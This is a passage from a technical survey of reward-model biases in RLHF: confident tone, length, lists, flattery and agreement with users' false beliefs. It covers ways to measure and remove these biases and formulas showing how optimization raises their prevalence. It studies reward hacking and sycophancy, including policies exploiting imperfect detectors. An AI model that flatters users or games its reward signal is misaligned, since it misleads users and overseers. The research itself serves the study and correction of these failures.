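|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | Lower | −14 points |
| Acknowledges thanks | Higher | About +5 points |
| Contains a link | Lower | No such feature |
| Repeats earlier text | Lower | No such feature |
| Tells the user they were right | Higher | No such feature |
| Mentions children | Not reported | +8 points |
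| Ends with a question like "Anything else?" | Not reported | +8 points |

The result for uncertainty fits the phrase counts from the other reader of the 2024 post. When only one response contained "I don't know", it won 42% of the time, and WIMHF's −14 points correspond to a 43% win rate. The result for thanks may explain why Riggs's test responses scored higher when the assistant thanked itself and then replied "No problem!", even though assistants in the training data never seemed to do this. Some users in those data do say thank you, and annotators slightly preferred responses that acknowledged it. The preference model may have learned to reward the exchange without learning which speaker should say each part.

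WIMHF missed links, even though a response with a link won only 17% of the time when the other had none. Such pairs make up less than 1% of the dataset, and an SAE with 32 features is unlikely to use one for something so rare. Riggs and Brinkmann's SAEs had about 32,000 features per layer, and Riggs's choice of extreme pairs favoured rare properties with large effects. The differences in the table may therefore come more from these choices than from whether the method uses text or activations.

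## Testing whether a category changes the score

Flattering responses may score higher than others only because they tend to be longer. Suppose a reward model gives every long response 3 points and every short one 1 point, whether or not it is flattering. If 80% of flattering responses are long, they average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 points. If only 20% of the other responses are long, they average 1.4. The 1.2-point difference comes entirely from length.

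If a researcher suspects that length explains the score difference between flattering and plain responses, they can compare responses of the same length. The difference should disappear if length was the cause. But this only works for properties that the researcher has thought of and can measure. A more direct test is to change the flattery and see whether the score changes. Researchers do this by editing either the response's text or the reward model's activations.

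### Editing the text

The score effect of a property is the average

E[r(x, y with the property) − r(x, y without it)]

where the two versions of the response y are otherwise identical. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, estimate it by having a language model rewrite responses to add or remove the property.

The language model often changes other things as well. Suppose flattery adds 0.2 points to the score and correct spelling adds 0.5, and a response with typos and no flattery scores 1.0. If the language model corrects the typos while adding flattery, the new version scores 1.7, and flattery seems to add 0.7. Now suppose the original has both typos and flattery, and scores 1.2. If the language model corrects the typos while removing the flattery, the score rises to 1.5, and flattery seems to lower the score by 0.3.

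Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. They would compare the flattering rewrite, which scores 1.7, with a second rewrite that removes the flattery, which scores 1.5. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the difference of 0.2 is the true effect of flattery. The problem also occurs with real data. When they reversed the sentiment of HH-RLHF responses and then reversed it back, ArmoRM's scores did not return to their original distribution.

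The correction provably works under two assumptions. The first is that side effects are the same whether the language model adds the property or removes it. This can easily fail for flattery, because adding a compliment lengthens a response and removing it shortens the response, so the two rewrites differ in length as well as flattery. The second is that side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the response has the property. This fails if, for example, typos lower the score more in a flattering response.

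A category's effect can also depend on whether the original response already belongs to it. Adding flattery to plain responses may change the score by a different amount than removing it from flattering ones, so Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately. The effect of adding flattery is more relevant for a policy that rarely flatters.

### Testing explanations in both directions

*RewardExplainer* uses edits to check explanations from a language model (the explainer). The explainer reads two responses to the same prompt and names a behaviour that is stronger in the higher-scoring one. Another language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it. The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations,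 then trains on comparisons between explanations that passed and ones that failed.

The researchers tested it on 300 new pairs of responses, with three explanations for each. The best explainers passed in both directions 48% of the time for the reward model FsfairX, 45% for RM-Mistral-7B and 41% for a small Skywork model. GPT-4o's own explanations passed 35% to 38% of the time. The results are modest, since edits that moved the score up or down at random would pass in both directions about 25% of the time, and a change of any size counts if it has the right sign.

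It helps to test a category by both adding and removing it, as one example shows. The question is why cattle can fly, and the proposed explanation is that the better response answers directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but it also made the response more accurate, because the original had suggested that cattle have wings. The removal was a cleaner test because it used a response that was already correct. Moving that response's conclusion from the beginning to the end lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Directness therefore seems to affect the score, but probably by less than the addition suggests.

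To find unwanted preferences in RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers took 50 pairs and, where the reward model disagreed with people, kept the explanations that passed the test in both directions. These explanations described six behaviours: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own context, adding uses beyond the question, assertive wording, and precise uncertainty ranges. The last two are compatible because a range such as "80–90% confidence" can sound more expert than a plain statement, whereas "I'm not sure" does not.

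The researchers then wrote these behaviours into rejected responses and trained RM-Mistral-7B on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary ones. Its accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same number of ordinary pairs alone raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the six behaviours.

### Editing the activations

Ablating a feature leaves the text unchanged, but the result can mislead because the edited activations may be unlike any the model produced in training. Suppose a researcher sets a length feature to zero on a 600-word response. Other features still reflect the 600 words, and later layers were never trained on that combination, which may be enough to change the score. The score may also change too little if other features carry the same information, as Riggs found with links and repetition.

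One precaution is to replace an activation with a typical value instead of zero. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) did this with individual neurons in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They looked for neurons whose activation at the last token rose or fell with any of five format properties: length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of words taken from the prompt. They then fixed these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. Medians gave better benchmark results than zeros. This fits the concern that zeros create unnatural activations, although benchmark accuracy tests this only indirectly.

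The intervention had little effect. When the better of two responses was the shorter one, FsfairX scored it higher 77.9% of the time before the intervention and 78.0% after. Subtracting 0.001 points per character instead raised this to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when the better response was longer. When the better response had fewer paragraphs, the intervention lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 74.9%.

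Shinoda and colleagues also used the edited FsfairX to choose training data for a Llama policy. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.8% to 39.5%, but its responses were only 1% shorter than those of a policy trained with the unedited model. With the simple length penalty, they were 21% shorter. Length therefore probably doesn't raise the score mainly through the neurons that track it most closely, or else other neurons make up for them.

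### Five reward models and their biases

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test in *One Bias After Another*. They measured biases by editing text, then tried to remove those biases from the activations. They tested three recent reward models from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and an older one from OpenAssistant built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

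To remove a bias, they average the last-layer vectors of responses with the property, subtract the average for responses without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they then remove, or "null":

h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the scalar head is linear, nulling p subtracts (p · h)(w · p) from the score, where w is the head's weight vector. Suppose p stands for hedging, p · h is 4 for a hedged response and 1 for a direct one, and w · p is −2. The direction then contributes −8 to the hedged response's score and −2 to the direct one's, and nulling removes this difference of 6. No later layers process the edited vector, so nulling is equivalent to changing the head's weights.

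The table shows three of the biases. The columns for verbose and hedged answers show how much editing the correct answer changed, in percentage points, how often the reward model preferred it to a wrong one. The last column shows how often the model favoured a wrong answer after the user suggested it, on questions the model had judged correctly.

| Reward model | Verbose | Verbose, after nulling | Hedged | Hedged, after nulling | Favours user's wrong answer |
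|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | −9.4 | +3.6 | 63.3% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | −30.6 | +1.5 | 43.1% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | −23.1 | −1.8 | 23.7% |
| Ai2 Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | −22.6 | −0.5 | 58.3% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | −27.1 | −0.8 | 30.8% |

**Confident tone.** Adding the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" made every reward model less accurate, by 22.6 points on average. Even when both versions of an answer were wrong, the Skywork Llama model scored the direct one higher 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The Ai2 model was an exception on one benchmark, scoring the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

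Nulling removed nearly all of this bias and made the preference more sensible. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Skywork Llama model had almost always preferred direct wording, whether or not it ranked the answers correctly. After nulling, it preferred direct wording for 65% of the questions whose answers it ranked correctly and 34% of those it got wrong.

These tests used the same hedge as the examples the researchers had computed the direction from. The effect on ordinary responses was weaker. In 257 cases where nulling changed which response scored higher, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response 3.3 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty and the other 2.4.

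**Length.** The DeBERTa model gave verbose answers to maths problems much higher scores, while the four newer models gave them lower scores. The newer models' developers had selected training data to avoid a preference for length, and may have overcorrected. But among 64 ordinary answers to the same maths problem, the newer models' scores were almost uncorrelated with length (correlations between −0.02 and 0.03), so the lower scores may be due more to padding, or to mistakes that the rewriting model introduced, than to length itself. Nulling removed most of the bias in four of the five models.

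**Agreement with the user.** All five models sometimes stopped favoring the correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. The DeBERTa figure probably overstates that model's tendency to agree, because it also stopped favoring the correct answer 40% of the time when the user suggested that answer. Any added sentence seems to change its scores. The Ai2 model still favored the correct answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, so its 58% figure for wrong suggestions is better evidence of agreement.

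Nulling did not work well here. On one benchmark, it reduced the Skywork Qwen3 8B model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced how often a correct suggestion fixed an answer the model had got wrong by itself, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths problems, it made the Ai2 model more likely to accept wrong suggestions and much less likely to accept correct ones. A user's suggestion is often useful evidence about the right answer, and one direction seems to carry both the useful and the harmful influence.

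**Answer order.** All five models were more accurate when the correct option appeared in certain positions. When the options were listed in a sentence, the newer models generally favoured the first option and DeBERTa favoured the last. The Skywork Llama model's accuracy gap between positions was 24.3 points on maths problems but at most 3.1 on the other benchmarks. Nulling reduced the maths gap only to 19.1 points.

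**Model-specific style.** Fein and colleagues measured how much more predictable a response was to one language model than to nine others, and correlated this with the score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This evidence is weaker than for the other biases because it involves no edits. The calculation also pooled responses to 2,400 prompts, so some of the correlation may reflect which prompts get high scores.

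The paper classes style, like agreement, as too complex for a linear fix, but its measurements don't establish this for style. After the researchers removed a single direction, a classifier could barely recognize style any more, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.62. For length, which the paper classes as simple, the AUC after the same step was 0.51 to 0.77.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers nulled length, order and hedging together. But nulling can change the scale of the scores. In one Skywork model, nulling hedging alone shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. If developers trained with the same KL weight β and didn't rescale the scores, the penalty for drifting from the reference model would then count about four times as much relative to the scores.

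An older length correction, which fits one relationship between length and score across all prompts, shows again why scores need to be compared within prompts. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 but raised the average within-prompt correlation slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Nulling reduced the within-prompt correlation to 0.04.

### Which categories recur

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested language that validates the user, which is closer to praising the user than to agreeing with the user's answer. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, and had GPT-4o produce answers with and without this language, using the double rewriting from *RATE*. They did the same for length, lists, jargon and vagueness with other questions, and asked three people to judge each pair.

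The four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, showed no general preference for flattery. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Three chatbot judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Training a policy on chatbot judgments may therefore reward flattery more than training it against these reward models.

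The reward models differed more from people on other properties. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. A preference for lists may explain part of this, because in the paper's example the vague answer is a series of headed points and the specific one is prose. The reward models chose list formatting 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

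Together with the findings from sparse features and preference data, these tests suggest the following list.

| Category | Effect on the score | How widely it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | Raises it | All five models in Fein and colleagues; also Riggs and Brinkmann's model and RM-Mistral-7B |
| Agreement with the user's claim | Usually raises it | All five models, at very different rates; Riggs and Brinkmann's model rewarded "You're right" |
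| Lists and headings | Raises it | All or most of the four models in Bharadwaj and colleagues; people often agree |
| Vagueness and jargon | Higher than people would give | Average of the same four models |
| Length | Raises or lowers it | Depends on the model, the prompt and how the text becomes longer |
| Praise for the user | Little average effect | The same four models; chatbot judges favour it |

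Of these categories, confident tone affects the score most consistently. Agreement is less consistent, since the two reward models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* did not give higher scores to responses that showed it.

### Where the categories come from

Some of these preferences start in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from their reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair was a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, although people chose jargon in only 20.9% of the edited pairs. In ordinary data, jargon probably accompanies something people like, such as expertise, and the reward models partly learned to score the jargon itself highly. This is the same confusion as between flattery and length, but it arises during the reward model's training.

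Further training can change a reward model's preferences. The researchers trained the models on 500 to 1,000 more pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted property. The rate at which the models chose jargon fell by 26 percentage points, and the rate for vagueness fell by 30. The rate for flattery fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance.

Other preferences come from the language model that a reward model is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models, built on either Llama or Google's Gemma, to score single-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The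 differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

The same contrast appears in the original language models, before any reward training. To show this, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as a reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_Llama(y|x) / π_Gemma(y|x)) + c(x)

To turn Gemma into Llama through RLHF with KL weight β, developers would need a reward equal to β times the log ratio of Llama's probability for a response to Gemma's, plus a constant c(x) for each prompt. Words that both models almost never use can have extreme ratios, so the researchers weighted each word's log ratio by its average probability under the two models. "Freedom" then scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

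They also trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was largest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Training on more data narrowed it further, and about 100,000 preference pairs mostly closed it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much data. Two reward models from another group, trained on more than 630,000 pairs, also kept a large gap, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text.

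These differences may matter less in long responses, but methods that examine only the preference data would miss them. The model that a reward model is built on seems to matter less for confident tone. Skywork used the same training process for two 8-billion-parameter models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and hedging lowered their accuracy by similar amounts, 23.1 and 27.1 points.

### What happens after a bias is removed

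Removing one bias from a reward model can make a policy worse in another way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy against the Skywork Llama 3.1 8B reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of response. The penalty made responses shorter, as intended. It also made the policy express more confidence and give fewer correct answers to open-ended trivia questions, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

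Without the length penalty, the policy's confidence stayed at its original level, even though this reward model strongly prefers direct answers to hedged ones. A large effect on the score was therefore not enough to make a confident tone more common. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty redirected the policy towards other ways of raising its score. The penalty may also have reduced hedging simply because hedges and caveats add length. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points.

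Tests on a fixed set of responses can't reveal such a change, because the trained policy writes different responses. The paper proves that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on fixed data, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every response. None of the 30 published corrections it reviews included enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. The paper recommends optimizing at least two policies against the corrected reward model and measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of their responses.

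## Why optimization makes some categories more common

How common a property becomes during training depends on how it affects the score, how often the policy already shows it, and which other properties tend to occur with it. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, a short calculation combines these factors.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Written out for a single prompt, the objective with the KL penalty is

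Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the probabilities π(y) have to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier c, a standard device for maximizing under a constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β · (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + c = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the best policy:

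π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's responses. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The best policy is therefore the starting policy with every response reweighted by its score. If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 2.72 when β is 1 and by 54.6 when β is 0.25. A response with zero probability under the starting policy stays at zero, however high its score.

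Real training adjusts the weights of a network, so it can't set each probability separately. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how π* still bears on it. They rewrite the objective as

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so any policy's objective falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from π*. Raising the objective therefore brings the policy closer to π*, but training may stop well before the policy reaches it. In Wang and colleagues' runs with β at 0.005, policies had moved 41 to 49 times the relevant covariance after 200 steps, compared with a 1/β of 200.

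### From scores to prevalence

Let g(y) be 1 if a response has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The property's prevalence under the starting policy is the average of g. Under π*, it is the average of g · exp(r/β) over the starting policy's responses, divided by Z. The difference between the two is

change in prevalence = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

because the covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Shapira and colleagues prove this for any bounded g, so it also works for a property that comes in degrees, such as length. Their β is the inverse of the KL weight, which means that their formulas contain βr where these contain r/β.

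When β is large compared with the differences in score, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1. The formula then simplifies to

change in prevalence ≈ Cov(g, r) / β

For a yes-or-no property with prevalence p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the score gap, which is the average score of responses with the property minus the average score of those without it. The exact result is easiest to write with odds, p/(1 − p):

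new odds = old odds × m₁/m₀

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among responses with the property, and m₀ is the average among the rest.

Suppose β is 1 and every response in a category scores exactly one point more than every response outside it. Then m₁/m₀ is 2.72. If the category's prevalence is 20%, its odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, which raises its prevalence to 40%. The first-order formula gives 20% + 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 36%. With the same score gap, a category with a prevalence of 0.1% rises only to 0.27%. The table repeats the calculation for other KL weights.

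| KL weight β | From 0.1%, exact | From 0.1%, first-order | From 20%, exact | From 20%, first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.12% | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.20% | 40% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 5.2% | 0.50% | 93% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 1.1% | 99.98% | 180% |

The first-order formula works well in the top row but gives an impossible prevalence in the bottom row. With strong enough optimization, almost all responses from π* belong to the category, even if only one in a thousand did before optimization.

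A real training run may never get there, because it learns only from responses that the policy writes during training. GRPO is an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour's log-odds under GRPO grow in proportion to both its score advantage and p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's probability, so a rare behaviour also grows more slowly at first.

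In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this with small language models that played text puzzles. A key usually opened a chest, but after the key had failed twice it was better to try a hammer. The researchers controlled how often the models' original training data showed this switch, then trained the models with GRPO. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. GRPO also cut the small probability the models had given the switch by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

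Whether a run learned the switch depended on the number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run had a 50% chance of learning it when the starting model's probabilities implied about 35 such groups, and a 90% chance at about 80. With four or eight times as much training as before, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had seemed unlearnable. These thresholds probably don't carry over to chatbots, since the puzzles gave a reward of either 0 or 1 and the training had no KL penalty. But the same obstacle exists for any behaviour that the policy hardly ever tries.

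### Why a large score effect is not enough

The covariance includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany a property. In the earlier example with flattery and length, flattery itself had no effect on the score, but long responses scored two points more than short ones, and 80% of flattering responses were long, compared with 20% of the others. If 20% of the starting policy's responses are flattering and β is 1, the best policy flatters 40% of the time. This is almost the same increase as in the first example, where the category itself earned a point.

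As optimization gets stronger, a category that earns a point by itself approaches 100% of responses. Flattery earns nothing by itself and can't exceed 50%, because the best policy writes only long responses and half of those contain flattery. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls such an unrewarded property a hitchhiker.

A feature can also raise scores without becoming more common. Suppose adding a list of sources raises any response's score by one point, but the policy mostly adds such lists to answers that are a point worse for other reasons. The average scores with and without lists are then equal, so the covariance is zero and weak optimization leaves lists as common as before. Edits like those in *RATE* would correctly find a score effect of one point, but a forecast based only on that effect would wrongly predict that lists become more common.

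For clusters of responses, the first-order formula becomes

change in prevalence of cluster k ≈ p_k · (r̄_k − r̄) / β

where p_k is the cluster's prevalence, r̄_k is its average score, and r̄ is the average score of all responses to the prompt. As with scores, a researcher has to work within each prompt and then average the results. Suppose 10% of all responses are refusals. If the policy refuses every prompt 10% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.09 for each prompt, and a score gap can change how often it refuses. If it always refuses a tenth of the prompts and never refuses the others, p(1 − p) is zero everywhere. Reweighting then can't change the refusal rate, whatever scores refusals get.

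Responses from other chatbots are a poor substitute for the policy's own, because other chatbots use lists or apologies at different rates and alongside different features. Even a sample from the right policy can contain too little data on rare categories. With 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, a category with a prevalence of 0.1% will appear about three times, which is too few to estimate its score gap.

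Under weak optimization, the average score rises by approximately the within-prompt variance of the score divided by β. Part of this gain comes from moving between clusters, for example by writing more lists, and the rest comes from choosing better responses within each cluster. The fraction that comes from moving between clusters equals the share of the variance that the clusters explain. If the clusters explain only 10% of the variance, 90% of the early gain comes from changes they don't describe.

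### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling needs no idealized optimum, because its effect on prevalence can be calculated exactly. Let U(y) be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than y. If y is one of the N candidates, it wins when the other N − 1 all score no higher, which has a probability of U(y)^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies each response's probability by N · U(y)^(N−1), assuming that no two responses tie. Shapira and colleagues derive the change in prevalence from this:

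change in prevalence = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This has the same form as before, with the weight U^(N−1) in place of exp(r/β). The average of U^(N−1) is 1/N, so multiplying by N is the same as dividing by the average weight.

Only the ranking of the responses counts. A response that beats all others by 0.1 points gains as much as one that beats them by 10. For N = 2 the formula reduces to

change in prevalence = p(1 − p)(2W − 1)

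where W is the chance that a random response with the property outscores a random response without it. If p is 20% and W is 73%, prevalence rises to 27%.

A rare category again stays rare unless there are many candidates. Even if all its responses outscore all others, one can be selected only when at least one is among the N candidates. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the category's starting share. At N = 16, a category that starts at 20% can reach 97%, but one that starts at 0.1% can reach only 1.6%. At N = 256, the rarer category can reach 23%.

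### When stronger optimization reverses the change

A category can become more common under weak optimization and less common under strong optimization. The simplest reason is that a higher-scoring category grows faster. Suppose three categories make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a policy's responses and score 0, 1 and 2 points. The middle category scores above the average of 0.5, and at β = 1 it grows from 30% to 38%. Under stronger optimization, at β = 0.25, it falls to 5% because the best category now has 95%.

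With only two categories, the reversal comes from a few very high scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every response that agrees with the user's false belief scores 1, while most responses that correct the user score 0 and a small fraction score far more. If 20% of responses agree and 1% of the correcting responses score 5, the correcting responses average 0.05, which is 0.95 points below the agreeing ones. The first-order formula therefore always predicts that agreement will become more common.

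| Optimization | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| KL weight β = 2 | 27% |
| KL weight β = 1 | 22% |
| KL weight β = 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Best of 4 | 57% |
| Best of 16 | 86% |
| Best of 256 | 13% |

At β = 0.5, a response that scores 5 gets a weight of exp(10), or about 22,000, compared with 7.4 for one that scores 1, so the rare corrections outweigh everything else. In best-of-N, the reversal happens when N is large enough that the candidates usually include a correction.

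The reversal is welcome here, but the opposite reversal is also possible. A reward model might usually prefer corrections but give a few agreeing responses extremely high scores. The average score gap would not reveal this risk, and the sample might include none of those high-scoring responses. If they make up 1% of the agreeing responses, a random sample of 64 agreeing responses has a 53% chance of containing none.

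Another result from Shapira and colleagues suggests how to detect a reversal. As optimization gets stronger, the rate at which prevalence changes with 1/β equals the covariance between the property and the score under the *current* best policy:

d(prevalence) / d(1/β) = Cov_π*(g, r)

The covariance under the starting policy gives only the initial direction of change in a category's frequency. A developer who samples new responses during training and recalculates the covariance may find that it has shrunk or changed sign.

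### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues developed this theory to explain sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They first explain how a reward model would come to score agreement higher, using mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the average score gap in these pairs equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing response.

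A category can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose all correcting responses score 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0.41 and the other 10% score −4.60. The first group of agreeing responses beats correcting responses 60% of the time, and the second group beats them 1% of the time. Agreement therefore wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average score is −0.09, so weak optimization would make it slightly less common. When people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, even the average log-odds can have the wrong sign, and the paper gives an example with four responses.

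Raters may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the responses, but they haven't tested this.

Their experiments start from factual questions, mostly from the TriviaQA and TruthfulQA benchmarks. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer. For example, after asking whether muscle can turn into fat, the user adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the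 responses.

Responses that agreed with the user had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. Corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, which fits the mixed results for agreement in other tests.

The figure is less precise than it looks. The two instructions may produce different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the agreeing responses may score higher because they sound encouraging or assertive. They didn't control for length or sentiment. A few prompts don't involve a false belief, such as one in which the user suggests that the assistant's favourite colour is blue. The paper also lists a template in which the user suggests the correct answer, and agreeing with that would not be sycophantic.

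Generating equal numbers of both kinds of response makes the score gap easier to measure, but doesn't show how often a policy would produce each kind. If a policy corrects the user nearly every time, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so weak optimization would barely increase agreement even where the gap is positive. The 30% to 40% is therefore the share of prompts on which weak optimization would push towards agreement, and doesn't show how much more often a trained policy would agree.

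To test the predicted direction, the researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the score gap. They applied best-of-N to a different language model, a Llama 3 policy that had not yet gone through RLHF, and used the same reward model to choose the winners. As N grew, the winning response agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

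This success was partly guaranteed, because a reward model that scores agreement higher will usually select responses that agree. The more informative finding is that score gaps measured on one model's responses, written under special instructions, correctly predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary responses. The theory requires samples from the policy itself, but this result suggests that substitutes can work when only the direction matters.

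Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of the Llama policy that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original. This is weaker evidence for the theory. They don't say which reward model the training used, so readers can't check the increase against a measured gap.

### A penalty that keeps agreement constant

The same formulas show how large a penalty has to be to stop a category from growing. Shapira and colleagues subtract a constant λ from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. In terms of the KL weight, the smallest sufficient penalty for a prompt is

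λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

If every agreeing response scores one point more than every other response, m₁/m₀ is exp(1/β) and λ is 1, so the penalty cancels the advantage. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, agreement wouldn't increase even without the penalty, so λ is zero.

This penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the best policy without it, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. Every agreeing response loses the same number of points, so the penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing responses or among correcting ones. Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take too much compute in a large training run, so the paper also describes using a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps the average rate of agreement constant, although the rate can rise on some prompts and fall on others.

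The penalty requires a detector that can identify, during training, whether the user's belief is false and whether the response endorses it. The detector could be a language model judge, a small classifier or a probe on the policy's activations. All of them make mistakes, especially when a response endorses a belief only through what it emphasizes or leaves out. Training will reward the policy for exploiting those mistakes.

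Even a good detector may fail under strong optimization. Suppose 20% of responses agree with the user, agreement adds one point to the score, and the detector misses a tenth of the agreeing responses. With λ = 1 and β = 1, agreement rises only to 23%. With stronger optimization, at β = 0.25, it rises to 61%, compared with 93% without a penalty, and most of the agreeing responses are of a kind the detector misses. The share of responses detected as agreeing falls from 18% to 9%, so agreement would appear to have become less common.

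Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty. They point to earlier work in which subtracting a probe's output from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. They leave open whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of a policy's other abilities than a cruder one. The theory guarantees only that the penalized policy stays as close as possible to the unpenalized one in KL divergence, which does not measure whether the changes make responses worse.

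## Forecasts compared with actual training runs

If the covariance formula is right, a developer needs only a sample of a policy's responses and their scores to predict, before training starts, how the policy will respond to a change in its reward model. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested this by altering what a reward model favours, recording their forecasts, and then training policies to check the forecasts.

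### The testbed

The experiment reuses the policies and reward models of *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, which mostly the same researchers had published a month earlier. In that study, Wang and colleagues tracked two scores. The *proxy* score comes from the reward model that the policy trains against. The *gold* score is the average of two much larger Skywork reward models, which are better judges but not perfect ones. Both are in standard deviations, and the difference between them is the "rent":

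rent = proxy score − gold score

Rent grows when a policy raises its proxy score without a matching rise in the gold score. After 600 training steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score mostly levelled off instead of falling.

To find out which features the proxy rewarded, the researchers collected 228 pairs of responses with nearly equal gold scores but very different proxy scores. A language model listed the differences within each pair, and k-means sorted its 2,369 descriptions into 25 categories. Five appeared mainly in the responses with higher proxy scores: structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of external resources, and disclaimers.

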